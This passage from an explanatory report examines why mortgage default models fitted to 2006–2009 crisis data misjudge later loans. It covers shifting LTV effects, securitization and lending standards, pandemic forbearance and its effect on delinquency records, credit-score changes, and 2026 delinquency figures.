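D = (β₀ + β₁δ₀ₛ) + β₁δ₁ₛ LTV + (β₁νₛ + ε)

(Kiefer and Mayock's printed version omits the β₁ in the first bracket, which doesn't affect the argument.)

A lender that fits defaults to LTV therefore estimates the product β₁δ₁ₛ. If δ₁ₛ is five times as large before a crash as before a boom, the estimated weight on LTV is also five times as large. The intercept changes too. More loans from the same year make the estimate more precise but no more suitable for another year. A more flexible algorithm has the same problem. For example, a decision tree that groups all loans with an LTV above 90% assigns them the default rate they had under that year's prices.

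### A 90% loan in two housing markets

Suppose a borrower buys a $300,000 home with a $270,000 loan, an LTV of 90%, and has not yet repaid any principal. If the home's price rises by 10% to $330,000, the LTV falls to 82%. If the price instead falls by 20% to $240,000, the LTV rises to 112.5%, and the borrower owes $30,000 more than the home is worth.

Home prices don't all change by the average amount, so the table below assumes that price changes are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It also assumes that 20% of borrowers with negative equity default, compared with 2% of other borrowers. In the notation above, β₀ is 0.02 and β₁ is 0.18 in both markets.

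| | Prices rise 10% on average | Prices fall 20% on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of negative equity, 90% LTV | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| Chance of negative equity, 60% LTV | about 0% | 2.3% |
| Default rate, 90% LTV | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| Default rate, 60% LTV | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Default rate added by 30 more points of LTV | 0.4 points | 14.7 points |

The effect of LTV is 36 times as large in the falling market, although borrowers respond to negative equity in the same way in both. For loans at 90% LTV, a model fitted to the falling market would predict seven times as many defaults as occur in the rising market, and a model fitted to the rising market would miss 86% of the defaults in the falling one.

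Adding the average price change as an input only partly fixes the problem. In the example, the switch from rising to falling prices multiplies the odds of default by 8.4 for the 90% loan but by only 1.2 for the 60% loan, so no single weight on price changes can fit both. This may be one reason Kiefer and Mayock's perfect-foresight models still had large errors. A model that recalculates each loan's LTV as prices change does better because it measures negative equity more directly, but the lender still has to forecast prices.

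If default requires a liquidity shock as well as negative equity, the risk can vary even more between years. Suppose 5% of households suffer a shock in the rising market and 10% in the falling one, independently of their equity. The chance that the 90% loan meets both conditions then goes from 0.1% to 8.4%, a 74-fold increase, compared with a 37-fold increase if negative equity alone is enough.

### What households reported

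Because servicing records contain so little about the household after closing, Kiefer and Mayock used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics to test whether the link between LTV and later negative equity really changes over time. This survey has followed a representative sample of American households since 1968, and it took place every two years from 1999 to 2017. For each household with a mortgage, the researchers compared the LTV in one survey, including any second mortgage, with whether the household had negative equity in the next.

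The table shows how much the chance of negative equity two years later rises with each extra ten percentage points of LTV. The last column uses the mortgage records to compare defaults on purchase loans with LTVs above 99% to defaults on those with LTVs of 60% or less.

| Year | Added chance of negative equity, all mortgages | Added chance of negative equity, new loans | Added default rate, high-LTV purchase loans |
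|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | – |
| 2001 | 1.1 | −0.2 | – |
| 2003 | 1.0 | 1.4 | – |
| 2005 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 9.7 points |
| 2007 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| 2009 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 2011 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 2013 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2015 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Across all mortgages, the link between LTV and negative equity was about five times as strong in 2009 as around 2000, and by 2015 it had fallen most of the way back. (The 2009 figure relates LTV in 2009 to negative equity in 2011.) The slope δ₁ₛ in the derivation therefore changes a great deal, in the direction expected from house prices.

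Negative equity rose most among new borrowers. Of the households that took out a mortgage in 2007, 2.2% had negative equity that year and 24.6% had it by 2009. Across all mortgaged households, the share rose from 2.2% to 8.9%. The 24.6% is based on only 108 households, so its margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way. Households also estimated their own home values. Kiefer and Mayock kept only households that hadn't moved between surveys, which excluded families that had already lost their homes to foreclosure and probably makes the crisis look milder than it was.

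The survey also suggests that some inputs are steadier than LTV. A household spending 17% of its income on mortgage payments could expect to spend between 15.2% and 16.4% two years later, whichever survey Kiefer and Mayock used to make the prediction. That average describes the typical household, but it is little guide to the minority whose incomes collapse, who account for most defaults. The link between LTV and savings was less steady. In every survey, highly leveraged households had less wealth outside their homes two years later, but the gap varied several-fold. This matters because a household with savings can keep paying through unemployment.

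The shifting link between LTV and negative equity doesn't seem to explain everything. If β₁ were constant and negative equity were the only trigger, the last two columns of the table would rise and fall in proportion. But between 2007 and 2009, the survey slope for new loans fell by 45%, while the effect of high LTV on defaults fell by 85%. The comparison is rough, because the survey samples are small and, as the previous section explained, the weight on FHA loans captures part of the risk of high LTVs. Still, the double-trigger account would predict this mismatch if new job losses matter, since the unemployment rate doubled after the 2007 loans were made and barely changed after the 2009 loans were made. The mismatch would also appear if lenders had become more careful about things that aren't in the records.

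### The Lucas critique

In the derivation, a given LTV implies a different risk when house prices move, even if nobody changes their behaviour. In a second group of explanations, people did behave differently.

This argument is an instance of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976 about models that governments used to evaluate economic policy. People base their decisions on what they expect to happen, and statistical relationships in past data reflect those decisions. When a new policy or a new market changes their expectations, people decide differently and the old relationships no longer hold.

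Borrowers choose their down payments partly based on where they expect house prices to go. Kiefer and Mayock draw on work by Bailey and colleagues, who found that optimism can raise or lower LTVs. An optimist may borrow more to buy a bigger house, but a pessimistic family that needs a house of a particular size may also borrow more, because a small down payment puts less of its own money at risk. The link between beliefs and borrowing was stronger when prices were falling. A 95% LTV can therefore come from an optimist in one year and a pessimist in another, and the two may respond very differently to negative equity.

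The swings in Kiefer and Mayock's LTV and credit-score effects are consistent with the Lucas critique, as they say. But the stand-in problem produces the same swings with no change in behaviour, so the swings alone can't establish that the critique applies. Kiefer and Mayock also note that economists who tested the critique on other models have mostly found little support for it, though some argue that the tests are too weak to detect it in small samples. Stronger evidence would show who changed their behaviour and why.

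### Lenders with less reason to check

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that the lenders changed. They distinguish hard information about a borrower, such as a credit score, which anyone can verify, from soft information, which is difficult to document. Soft information includes a loan officer's sense that the applicant may soon lose their job, or that the appraiser has inflated the home's value.

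Collecting soft information takes time and money. A lender that keeps its loans recovers this expense through fewer defaults, but one that sells them doesn't, because investors can't verify the information and pay the same price for any two loans with the same hard information. In a theoretical model of this decision, lenders stop collecting soft information once the chance of selling a loan is high enough.

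Suppose 100 applicants have identical scores and LTVs. Ninety of them have a 4% chance of default, and the other ten have a 40% chance, which only a careful interview would reveal. A lender that interviews everyone and rejects those ten has a default rate of 4%. A lender that skips the interviews lends to all 100 and has a default rate of 7.6%. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict 47% too few defaults for the second, and no one could detect the error in advance from the recorded scores and LTVs.

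Rajan and colleagues tested this on securitized subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006. Over that period, lenders went from securitizing about 30% of new subprime loans to almost 85%. Credit scores and LTVs together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders were putting less weight on everything else. Their model of 1997 to 2000 loans underpredicted later defaults by a growing margin as securitization spread. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores, high LTVs and little documentation, for whom a careful lender's own judgement would have been most useful. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the journal version of the study, adds that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

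Two of the researchers' checks address whether house prices were responsible instead. The model already underpredicted defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When the researchers kept refitting the model on more recent loans and added the actual change in state house prices over the two years after origination, about half of the prediction error remained. As a placebo test, they also fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the start of the period and applied it to loans made in 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still limited. That model's average error was close to zero.

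The pattern of errors is good evidence that borrowers got worse in ways the data didn't record. The evidence that securitization caused this is weaker, because the researchers didn't know how much each lender securitized. They used a market-wide trend instead, and anything else that worsened steadily after 2000 could have produced the same result. State average house prices also miss local falls, so house prices could still explain some of the remaining half.

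Hidden second mortgages are another possible reason. Gerardi and colleagues found that subprime loans with a reported LTV of exactly 80% defaulted much more often than loans just above or below that level. This is probably because many of these borrowers had taken out another loan for the rest of the price, and the data on the first loan often left out the second loan.

### Applicants who change with interest rates

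Breeden and Canals-Cerdá (2016), in *Consumer Risk Appetite, the Credit Cycle, and the Housing Bubble*, look instead at who applies. They studied fixed-rate first mortgages made from 2000 to 2009 and followed them to 2014, counting a loan as delinquent when it was 60 to 89 days late. This is a safer group than Rajan and colleagues' subprime loans. To compare cohorts, they split the log-odds of delinquency into three parts:

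log(p / (1 − p)) = F(age of loan) + G(cohort) + H(calendar date)

F is the usual rise and fall of risk over a loan's life. H is the effect of conditions that all loans face at the same time, including the economy, and the researchers estimated it separately for each state. G is the remaining difference between cohorts. The researchers then replaced G with the loans' recorded characteristics, including credit score, LTV, DTI and documentation, and measured how much of the cohort difference was left.

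Recorded characteristics explained only about half of the change in risk between years. The unexplained part rose steadily from a low in early 2003 to a peak in 2007, and it followed much the same path for borrowers with low, medium and high credit scores.

Breeden and Canals-Cerdá compared the unexplained risk with a Federal Reserve survey of senior loan officers and found that it was much more closely related to demand for mortgages than to lending standards. Its correlation with reported demand was −0.69, meaning that loans made when demand was strong tended to be safer than they looked, while the reverse was true when demand was weak. Demand tended to rise after mortgage rates had fallen for two years. The correlation with lending standards was weak, and risk was slightly higher when lenders reported tightening, the opposite of what would be expected if careless lending were responsible.

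The researchers attribute this to cautious households, which borrow when rates have fallen and stay away when borrowing gets more expensive. The people who still want a mortgage when it is more expensive are riskier in ways that a credit score doesn't capture. The researchers call this macroeconomic adverse selection. A lender could apply the same rules every year and still end up with a worse cohort.

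This reading is plausible, but ten years of cohorts contain only about one credit cycle, and any two series that swung once over that period will be correlated, positively or negatively. A loan's age is the current date minus its origination date, so a steady trend in risk can't be assigned to age, date or cohort without an extra assumption. The paper defines LTV as the balance divided by the home's current value, but labels the main results as an origination score. If the model used LTV at closing, some of the supposed difference in borrowers is the negative equity of people who bought near the peak.

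Both explanations involve a change in unrecorded characteristics, so a modeller would see conditional shift.

### Was the model wrong, or the forecast?

A lender can predict too few defaults because its model understates how borrowers respond to falling prices, or because it didn't expect prices to fall. Gerardi and colleagues separate the two with a simple identity, in which f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time:

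df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The first factor on the right is the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices, which a default model estimates. The second is the path of prices, which has to come from a forecast.

A lender can tell whether the economic forecast or the model failed by rerunning the old model with the economic conditions that actually occurred. Suppose the lender expects prices to rise and predicts that 4% of its loans will default, but prices fall and 12% default. If the model predicts 9% when given the actual prices, then five percentage points of the eight-point shortfall come from the forecast and three from the model.

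Gerardi and colleagues studied Massachusetts homeowners using records that follow each one from purchase to sale or foreclosure. They fitted models to data available at the end of 2004, then used actual later house prices to predict foreclosures through 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans.

| Data used to fit the model | Share of actual foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share of actual foreclosures predicted, 2005 buyers |
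|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004, rising prices only | almost 85% | 63% |
| 1990–2004, including the early-1990s fall | just over half | one-third |

Even a model fitted only to data from a period of rising prices would have predicted a large wave of foreclosures if given falling prices as an input. Owners in the data had different amounts of equity, and the model's curved form extended the relationship between equity and foreclosure to negative equity.

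More surprisingly, the second row shows that adding data from a real housing crash made the predictions worse. The researchers attribute this mainly to the subprime loans themselves. In the longer sample, subprime buyers were 3.4 times as likely to lose their homes as other buyers, compared with about 5.5 times in the shorter one. The older data included a relevant fall in house prices but few subprime buyers who had been through it, so including one crash in the data may not prepare a model for the next.

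The researchers also read what analysts at five large investment banks wrote at the time. In August 2005, one bank estimated losses on subprime securities under five scenarios. In the worst, which it called "meltdown", house prices fell by 5% a year for three years and losses reached 17.1% of the original loan balance. That was close to the losses of 17% to 22% that market prices and analysts' estimates implied for similar securities by 2008. But the bank had given the meltdown scenario a probability of 5%, so it added only about 0.9 percentage points to expected losses (0.05 × 17.1%).

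Some models were less accurate. The rating agency Standard & Poor's tested a scenario in which house prices fell by 30% for half the loans and 10% for the rest, and predicted losses of 5.8%. Analysts at one of the banks objected that their figure for the same scenario was more than twice as high. Standard & Poor's had considered a severe enough fall in prices but underestimated the losses it would cause.

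Gerardi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the house-price forecast, and they reject the view that investors lost money mostly because they couldn't judge loan quality. Their evidence supports the first point better than the second. Even with actual house prices, their better model missed 37% of the foreclosures among 2005 buyers, close to the shortfall of over 40% that An and colleagues found for 2006 subprime loans. Gerardi and colleagues accept that the remainder could be due to hidden deterioration in lending or to the model having the wrong shape for the relationship between prices and foreclosures. In 2008 they knew of no research that had separated the two.

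The errors that Rajan and colleagues found for 2001 to 2004 appeared while house prices were rising, so a misjudged response to falling prices can't easily explain them. A sharper test would compare loans made in different years but observed in the same town and month, with the same current equity and recorded characteristics, after adjusting for loan age. If the 2006 loans still defaulted more often than the 2003 loans, the difference would have to come from the borrowers or the terms of their loans.

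### Which explanations apply to loans made after 2010?

The stand-in problem applies to any period because house prices sometimes rise and sometimes fall. A model fitted to later loans can err in the opposite direction. By 2015, ten extra percentage points of LTV added only 1.5 percentage points to a household's chance of later negative equity, so a model fitted to loans from those years will give LTV a small weight and underestimate the risk of small down payments if prices drop.

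Rajan and colleagues' explanation is harder to apply to later years. Large prediction errors persisted after private securitization collapsed, although lenders still sold most of their mortgages. In the first three quarters of 2019, 42% of new first mortgages went to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac and another 19% went into securities guaranteed by Ginnie Mae, a federal agency. In principle, a lender that sells loans this way has the same weak incentive to collect soft information. But Kiefer and Mayock point out that it has to keep dealing with a few well-informed institutions, so careless lending can hurt it. The steep decline in unrecorded quality that Rajan and colleagues describe may therefore have been mostly limited to the boom, and a model fitted to the worst of those loans would apply it to later borrowers whom lenders had checked more carefully.

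Breeden and Canals-Cerdá's explanation implies that in any decade, with or without securitization, loans made after a long rise in mortgage rates will default more often than their recorded characteristics suggest. But the newest loans in their data date from 2009, so their results can't show whether this held in the very different market that followed. Borrowers' responses to negative equity can also change with government policy, as they did when lenders paused payments during the pandemic.

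## Which later conditions are missing from the crisis data?

The records of loans made from 2006 to 2009 contain no nationwide payment pause and no year in which mortgage rates more than doubled. Conditions like these can change the mix of loans, the risk of a given loan, and how defaults are recorded, so that the same missed payments count as a default in one year or data file but not in another.

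### Verified incomes

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's detailed rule, which took effect in January 2014, requires lenders to verify a borrower's income or assets and judge in good faith that the borrower can afford the payments. Lenders get the strongest legal protection by making "qualified mortgages", which have capped fees and terms of at most 30 years, and can't be interest-only or let the balance grow.

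During the boom, many lenders accepted whatever income the borrower stated, with little or no proof. Most of these low-documentation loans later disappeared, and a crisis model can adjust for that change in the mix if it includes documentation type as an input. If it doesn't, the default risk it associates with a given debt-to-income ratio (DTI) will also be wrong. Suppose that in 2006, 70% of loans with a recorded DTI of 36% had accurate incomes and a 4% chance of default, while the other 30% had inflated incomes and a 14% chance. The model would predict a 7% default rate for loans with that DTI. Once lenders verify every income, the true rate is 4%, so the model overpredicts defaults by 75%.

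The rule itself probably didn't cause much of the improvement after the crisis. Low-documentation lending had collapsed along with private-label securitization several years before 2014. Kiefer and Mayock's model of 2012 purchase loans also stayed fairly accurate for the 2013 to 2016 cohorts, with no visible break when the rule took effect. The rule may have mattered more by keeping low-documentation loans from returning as house prices recovered, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that.

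Lenders are again making loans to self-employed borrowers based on bank statements, and to landlords based on expected rent, and they sell many of these loans into private-label securities. *Conforming short-term delinquencies spike in second quarter* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that delinquencies rose over the year for most types of security issued without a government-backed guarantee.

### Mass unemployment with few foreclosures

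US unemployment rose from about 3.5% in February 2020 to about 15% in April, yet mortgage delinquencies declined, as Wachter (2021) points out. *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) describes this as unusual because missed payments normally rise when employment falls.

In the Federal Reserve's data for that study, unemployment rose from 4.5% to 9.6% between the first quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2009. The mortgage delinquency rate rose from 4.4% to 9.4%, or almost one percentage point for each point of unemployment. A modeller applying that ratio would have expected the jump in unemployment in early 2020 to add about 11 points to the delinquency rate. Instead, according to Fortune's *The lesson lenders learned from the Great Recession* (2021), the rate fell from 3% to 1.8% in the pandemic's first seven months.

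The one-for-one ratio reflects falling house prices as well as unemployment. Both occurred in the same quarters, so any simple fit to those years attributes some of the effect of falling prices to unemployment. In 2020, prices rose. Brookings' *Lessons learned from housing policy during COVID-19* notes that homeowners also entered the pandemic with much more equity than they had before the Great Recession. A borrower who lost a job could usually sell, so negative equity, one of the two conditions in the double-trigger account, was mostly absent.

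The government also weakened the link between losing a job and running out of money. It sent payments to most households and raised unemployment benefits. Under the CARES Act, passed in March 2020, borrowers with federally backed mortgages could ask for forbearance, which eventually let them postpone payments for up to 18 months without penalty. More than 80% of borrowers who missed a payment in the first three months enrolled, according to research quoted in Unassuming Economist's *Lessons Learned from Housing Policy during COVID-19*. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, estimated that forbearance peaked in June 2020 at 8.55% of all mortgages, or about 4.3 million homeowners.

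Cherry et al. (2021) provide the best available estimate of the prediction error. They used local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles to estimate how many people would normally have defaulted. The predicted mortgage default rate peaked at 6.8%, while the actual rate averaged below 2%, a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 million "missing defaults". The predicted peak is more than 240% above the actual average, but comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the error over the whole period. The researchers wanted to measure the effect of debt relief, so their estimate is only a rough guide to how a lender's crisis-based model would have performed.

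Gerardi, Lambie-Hanson and Willen (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Mortgage Borrower Policies and Outcomes during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, judge that forbearance and cheap refinancing relieved distress effectively, but stress that rising home equity was part of the reason. That limits what a modeller can learn from 2020, because if house prices fell during a future payment pause, some borrowers would still be unemployed when it ended and unable to sell for enough to repay the loan.

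### A paused payment in two kinds of record

The missing defaults may have been prevented, or they may have gone unrecorded. Many borrowers in forbearance made no payments for months, but the CARES Act required lenders to keep reporting them to credit bureaus as current if they had been current when the forbearance began. A measure based on bureau data therefore doesn't count those missed payments as delinquencies.

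McBride (2026) explains in *MBA*, a post in his housing newsletter, that the Mortgage Bankers Association's survey counted the same loans as delinquent. Its delinquency rate almost doubled in one quarter, from 4.36% at the end of March 2020 to 8.22% at the end of June. Depending on the dataset, a researcher could therefore conclude that mortgage borrowers were doing unusually well in 2020 or that they were in their worst trouble in about a decade.

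Both records are accurate, but how many defaults forbearance prevented depends on what counts as default. If it means going 90 days without paying, forbearance prevented few, and a crisis model's predictions were less wrong than they seemed. But forbearance did prevent most of the defaults that the model predicted and that didn't happen, if default means losing the home or costing the lender money. Foreclosures stayed low even after the pauses ended, which supports the view that forbearance prevented these losses rather than delaying them.

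Freddie Mac's public file uses the missed-payment approach. In *Semi-Structured Multi-State Delinquency Model for Mortgage Default*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and colleagues (2026) used the file to track about 150,000 loans month by month until the end of 2022. They sorted each loan into one of four states: less than 30 days late, 30 to 59 days, 60 to 89 days, and 90 days or more. Movements between the early states jumped during the pandemic. The researchers treated 90 days as final, so a loan that reached it could never return to good standing. A loan whose borrower paused payments for four months and then resumed them therefore counts as a permanent default.

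A pause like this also weakens the link between the probability of default (PD) and the loss. Suppose a $300,000 loan has a 6% chance of reaching 90 days late. With a crisis-era loss given default (LGD) of 35%, the expected loss is $6,300. If most borrowers who reach 90 days late resume paying and the average LGD is 3%, it is $540. A lender that updated its PD with pandemic records but kept its crisis LGD would overstate the expected loss more than tenfold.

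Medina-Olivares and colleagues added a yes-or-no input marking whether a month fell between March and December 2020. With that input included, they found that unemployment, consumer confidence and four other economic series added little to predictions for later loans. This doesn't mean that the economy is irrelevant to default, because they lagged every series by six months, which matched the wave of missed payments in April 2020 with the low unemployment of October 2019. The later loans, whose first payments fell between March 2018 and February 2019, went through the same pandemic as the training loans, so the test on these new borrowers covered hardly any new economic conditions.

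FHA loan records from the pandemic also obscure why borrowers fell behind. Servicers must give a reason for each new 90-day delinquency. In the last three months of 2020, they reported about 190,000 of these and attributed 78% to a "national emergency" and 2% to unemployment, according to *FHA Single Family Loan Performance Trends* (2026), published by HUD, the federal housing department that includes the FHA. The shares for the next three months, given in a later edition, were almost the same. Many borrowers in the emergency category had presumably lost jobs or hours, so a researcher testing the double-trigger account on these records would find almost no borrowers listed as unemployed.

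Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that servicers also significantly influenced who received forbearance and how it turned out. Two borrowers with the same loan and the same lost income could have different payment histories because different companies collected their payments.

### What the Federal Reserve and banks adjusted

The Federal Reserve (2020) warned in June 2020 that the pandemic could produce an unusual relationship between the economy and credit losses, partly because of the government's response. By the end of the year it had adjusted several of the stress-test models it uses to project large banks' losses in a recession.

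For some corporate and consumer loans, the Federal Reserve replaced the extreme unemployment figure for the second quarter of 2020 with a lower figure, averaged over earlier quarters. According to the December 2020 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Framework and Model Methodology*, this raised projected losses. The likely reason is that these models respond to how much conditions worsen from the starting point. If a scenario takes unemployment to 12%, a starting figure of 13% implies an improvement, while an averaged starting figure of 7% implies a severe recession.

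The supervisory model uses payment status as an input, but banks had reported mortgages in forbearance in different ways. The Federal Reserve therefore recalculated the status of these loans from items that all banks reported consistently, which again raised projected losses. It made the same correction in 2021, when it applied the unemployment averaging to car loans and credit cards but still not to mortgages.

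Neither test's adjustments directly accounted for the expanded government support. This was reasonable for a stress test, because many programmes were about to expire and supervisors wanted to know whether banks could survive without new ones. In a Census Bureau survey that the Federal Reserve cites, about 13% of mortgage borrowers in November 2020 had little or no confidence that they could make their next payment. However, a bank forecasting its actual losses would have overestimated them if it assumed no further help.

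Many banks added overlays, which are manual adjustments to a model's output, to account for relief programmes that were absent from the model's training data. Large banks increased their loss reserves sharply in the first half of 2020 and released much of the money in 2021, after the expected surge in defaults did not happen. These reserves covered all kinds of lending, so they don't measure the error of mortgage models alone.

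### Borrowers who hold cheap loans

The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage rose from a little over 3% at the start of 2022 to about 7% that October. On a $300,000 loan, the monthly payment of principal and interest is $1,265 at 3% and $1,996 at 7%. Most existing borrowers had fixed rates, so their payments didn't change.

By contrast, many borrowers in the crisis cohorts had above-market rates, because rates on new mortgages fell from over 6% in 2007 to about 5% in 2009. Only those with enough equity could refinance.

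A mortgage with a below-market rate makes default less likely among borrowers who could pay but might choose not to. If the market rate is 7%, the payments on a new $300,000 loan at 3% have a present value of about $190,000. Suppose the home was worth $333,000 at closing and its price falls by 20% to about $267,000. The borrower now owes about $33,000 more than the home is worth. But defaulting would mean giving up a $267,000 home to escape payments worth $190,000, so even a borrower who considers only the money has good reason to stay.

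This protection is much weaker for a borrower who has lost an income, who may have to sell and repay the full $300,000. If the double-trigger account is mostly right, low-rate loans should prevent fewer defaults in a recession than calculated. The size of the effect is unknown because the country has not had a large fall in house prices since rates rose. Low fixed payments have probably helped keep delinquencies down so far, as Yahoo Finance's *Americans Fall Further Behind On Debts, New York Fed Finds* reports.

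The rate rise also changed which loans remain in a portfolio. When rates fall, borrowers with good credit refinance and leave, and the remaining loans are riskier on average. After 2022, few borrowers had a reason to refinance, so those with good credit stayed. A model trained on how portfolios aged in the years after 2007 would predict more deterioration than occurs.

People who bought after 2022 have none of these advantages. They pay the higher rate, and many bought after prices had risen. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá's theory also predicts that this kind of cohort will be riskier than it looks.

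Rising insurance premiums can increase a borrower's monthly payment even when the mortgage rate is fixed, because most borrowers pay for home insurance along with the loan. If the premium rises from $2,000 to $4,000 a year, the borrower with a $1,265 payment owes another $167 a month, an increase of 13%. The DTI recorded at closing doesn't change, so a model fitted to origination data will miss the extra risk. Premiums have risen fastest in places exposed to storms and wildfires, where higher premiums can also make homes harder to sell.

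Insurance costs therefore make location harder to use as an input. McBride (2026) notes in *Q3 NY Fed Report* that Nevada, California, Florida and Arizona had the most borrowers who were seriously late on payments in the housing bust. A model trained on crisis data, with a separate weight for each state, would rate Florida as riskier because of a property bubble. Florida might be riskier than average again, but because of insurance costs and in different neighbourhoods.

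### Credit scores that are no longer the same measure

Credit scores were the steadiest input in Kiefer and Mayock's regressions, but several later changes affect what a given score means. During the pandemic, credit reports did not show paused mortgage payments or missed payments on federal student loans, which the government paused from 2020 to 2023. A borrower could therefore have a higher score in 2021 than the same financial habits would have earned in 2019. After student-loan reporting resumed, scores fell for many people who were already struggling. By the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student debt was more than 90 days late (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*).

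The credit-score formula is changing as well. For many years, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only older versions of the FICO score. In July 2025 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead. This score also uses recent changes in a borrower's balances, such as whether credit-card debt has been growing. Both scores run from 300 to 850, but a 700 on one doesn't imply the same risk as a 700 on the other.

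If a lender puts the new score into an old model, the same number corresponds to a different risk even though no borrower has changed, which is an artificial conditional shift. According to its *Modeled Loss Rates*, the Federal Reserve handles the general problem by converting other scores to FICO equivalents, because FICO scores are the most common in its historical data. This conversion can match the two scores on average, but it can't make them rank individual borrowers in the same order.

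Published statistics have the same problem. The New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) switched from an Equifax score to VantageScore 4.0 at the start of 2026, so part of any difference in credit scores between new borrowers in 2006 and 2026 comes from the switch.

In November 2025, Fannie Mae also removed the minimum credit score of 620 for loans that its automated underwriting software assesses. The software still weighs the borrower's whole credit history, so the change need not make lending much riskier. If it does bring in more borrowers with low scores, the mix of loans will move back towards that of the boom. Lenders have made almost no mortgages to such borrowers in recent years, so the crisis cohorts are one of the few large sources of evidence on how their loans perform. However, that evidence comes from a time when many lenders did not check incomes.

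### Mortgage performance in 2026

At the end of September 2026, 4.42% of US mortgages were at least one payment late, according to Mortgage Bankers Association figures that McBride reproduces. The rate had been 4.26% at the end of 2025, according to the association's *Mortgage Delinquencies Increase in the Fourth Quarter of 2025* (2026). Rates differ widely between types of loan. In the table below, seriously delinquent loans are those at least 90 days late or in foreclosure.

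| Loan type | Delinquent, third quarter of 2026 | Change over the year | Change over the year in seriously delinquent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mortgages | 4.42% | +0.43 points | +0.51 points |
| Conventional | 2.73% | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| FHA | 11.74% | +0.96 | +1.97 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 5.00% | +0.50 | +0.60 |

FHA loans are more than four times as likely to be late as conventional loans. Their seriously delinquent share rose about twice as much as their overall delinquency rate, which suggests that borrowers who fall behind are finding it harder to catch up. The association's head of industry analysis, Marina Walsh, points to changes over the past year that removed pandemic-era flexibility from relief programmes. If so, part of the increase is a change in the default record, because servicers could previously use relief plans to bring many late loans current, and fewer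 borrowers now qualify. A higher cost of living and a weaker group of recent borrowers would produce a similar pattern, and the national totals can't separate these explanations.

Other measures have worsened modestly from a low level. According to the New York Fed, 1.52% of mortgage debt became at least 90 days late in the year to the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.29% a year earlier. Derby reports that the equivalent share in the third quarter was still low by historical standards. Banks held $1.14 billion of repossessed homes, 20% more than a year before. But in *Q3 Update*, McBride (2026) expects no surge in foreclosures, because lending has been careful and most owners have substantial equity.

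That equity is unevenly spread. National house prices rose by roughly half between early 2020 and 2024. Someone who bought in early 2020 with a 90% loan, and whose home matched that rise, would have an LTV of about 60% without repaying any principal. A 20% fall in prices would raise it to 75%. The same fall would raise the LTV on a 90% loan taken out in 2025 to 112.5%, assuming prices had been flat until then. FHA borrowers can put down as little as 3.5%, and a recent buyer who did so would owe about 107% of the home's value after a 10% fall.

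### How 2026 compares with 2007

On two of the most widely watched indicators, 2026 looks almost the same as early 2007.

| Variable | 2007 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% (first quarter) | 4.1% (October) |
| Mortgages behind on payments | 4.4% (first quarter) | 4.4% (third quarter) |
| Credit scores of new borrowers | average of 705 for purchase loans | mostly above 760, few below 660 |
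| Proof of income | often weak or missing | verified for most loans |
| Market mortgage rates compared with existing loans | soon fell below them | well above those on loans from 2020 and 2021 |
| Homeowners' equity | shrinking as prices fell | substantial for most owners, thin for recent buyers with small down payments |

The two delinquency rates come from different sources, as do the credit scores, so small differences mean little. Still, neither unemployment nor current delinquency would have distinguished a market about to collapse from one with a much larger cushion. The main differences are in equity, documentation and the cost of existing loans. A model limited to standard facts at closing captures at most one of these, documentation.

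If prices fell sharply, the crisis-era weight on LTV would become relevant again, especially for recent buyers. In its 2021 stress test, the Federal Reserve still projected a strong effect of LTV in a severe recession. For borrowers with scores below 680, projected losses were 2.8% of the balance where the original LTV was 80% or less, and 7.1% where it was higher. For borrowers with scores of at least 740, the figures were 0.7% and 1.6%. The higher loss rates reflect both a higher chance of default and a smaller recovery from the sale of the home.

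Unemployment combined with negative equity could raise defaults again, although low-interest loans and new forbearance might limit the increase. The weights estimated from crisis data for low-documentation and adjustable-rate loans would apply to far fewer borrowers than in 2007.

The weight on FHA loans could be misleading, because in Kiefer and Mayock's regressions it slightly lowered predicted risk in 2007 but raised it sharply by 2015. A lender that went back to the 2007 weights in a falling market would correctly raise its risk estimates for loans with small down payments, but it would rate FHA borrowers as slightly less risky than otherwise similar borrowers while many FHA borrowers were losing their equity.

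## How can a lender tell that a model no longer fits?

With a 24-month definition of default, a lender has to wait two years to learn how today's loans turn out. The window for loans made in January 2007 closed in January 2009. Kiefer and Mayock's data include about 2.1 million purchase loans made in 2007 and 2008, almost all of them made before the results for the January 2007 loans were complete. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period".

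While lenders wait to see which loans default, they use the characteristics of new loans, which they know at closing, and missed payments, which start to appear within a few months. Neither measures the model's error directly.

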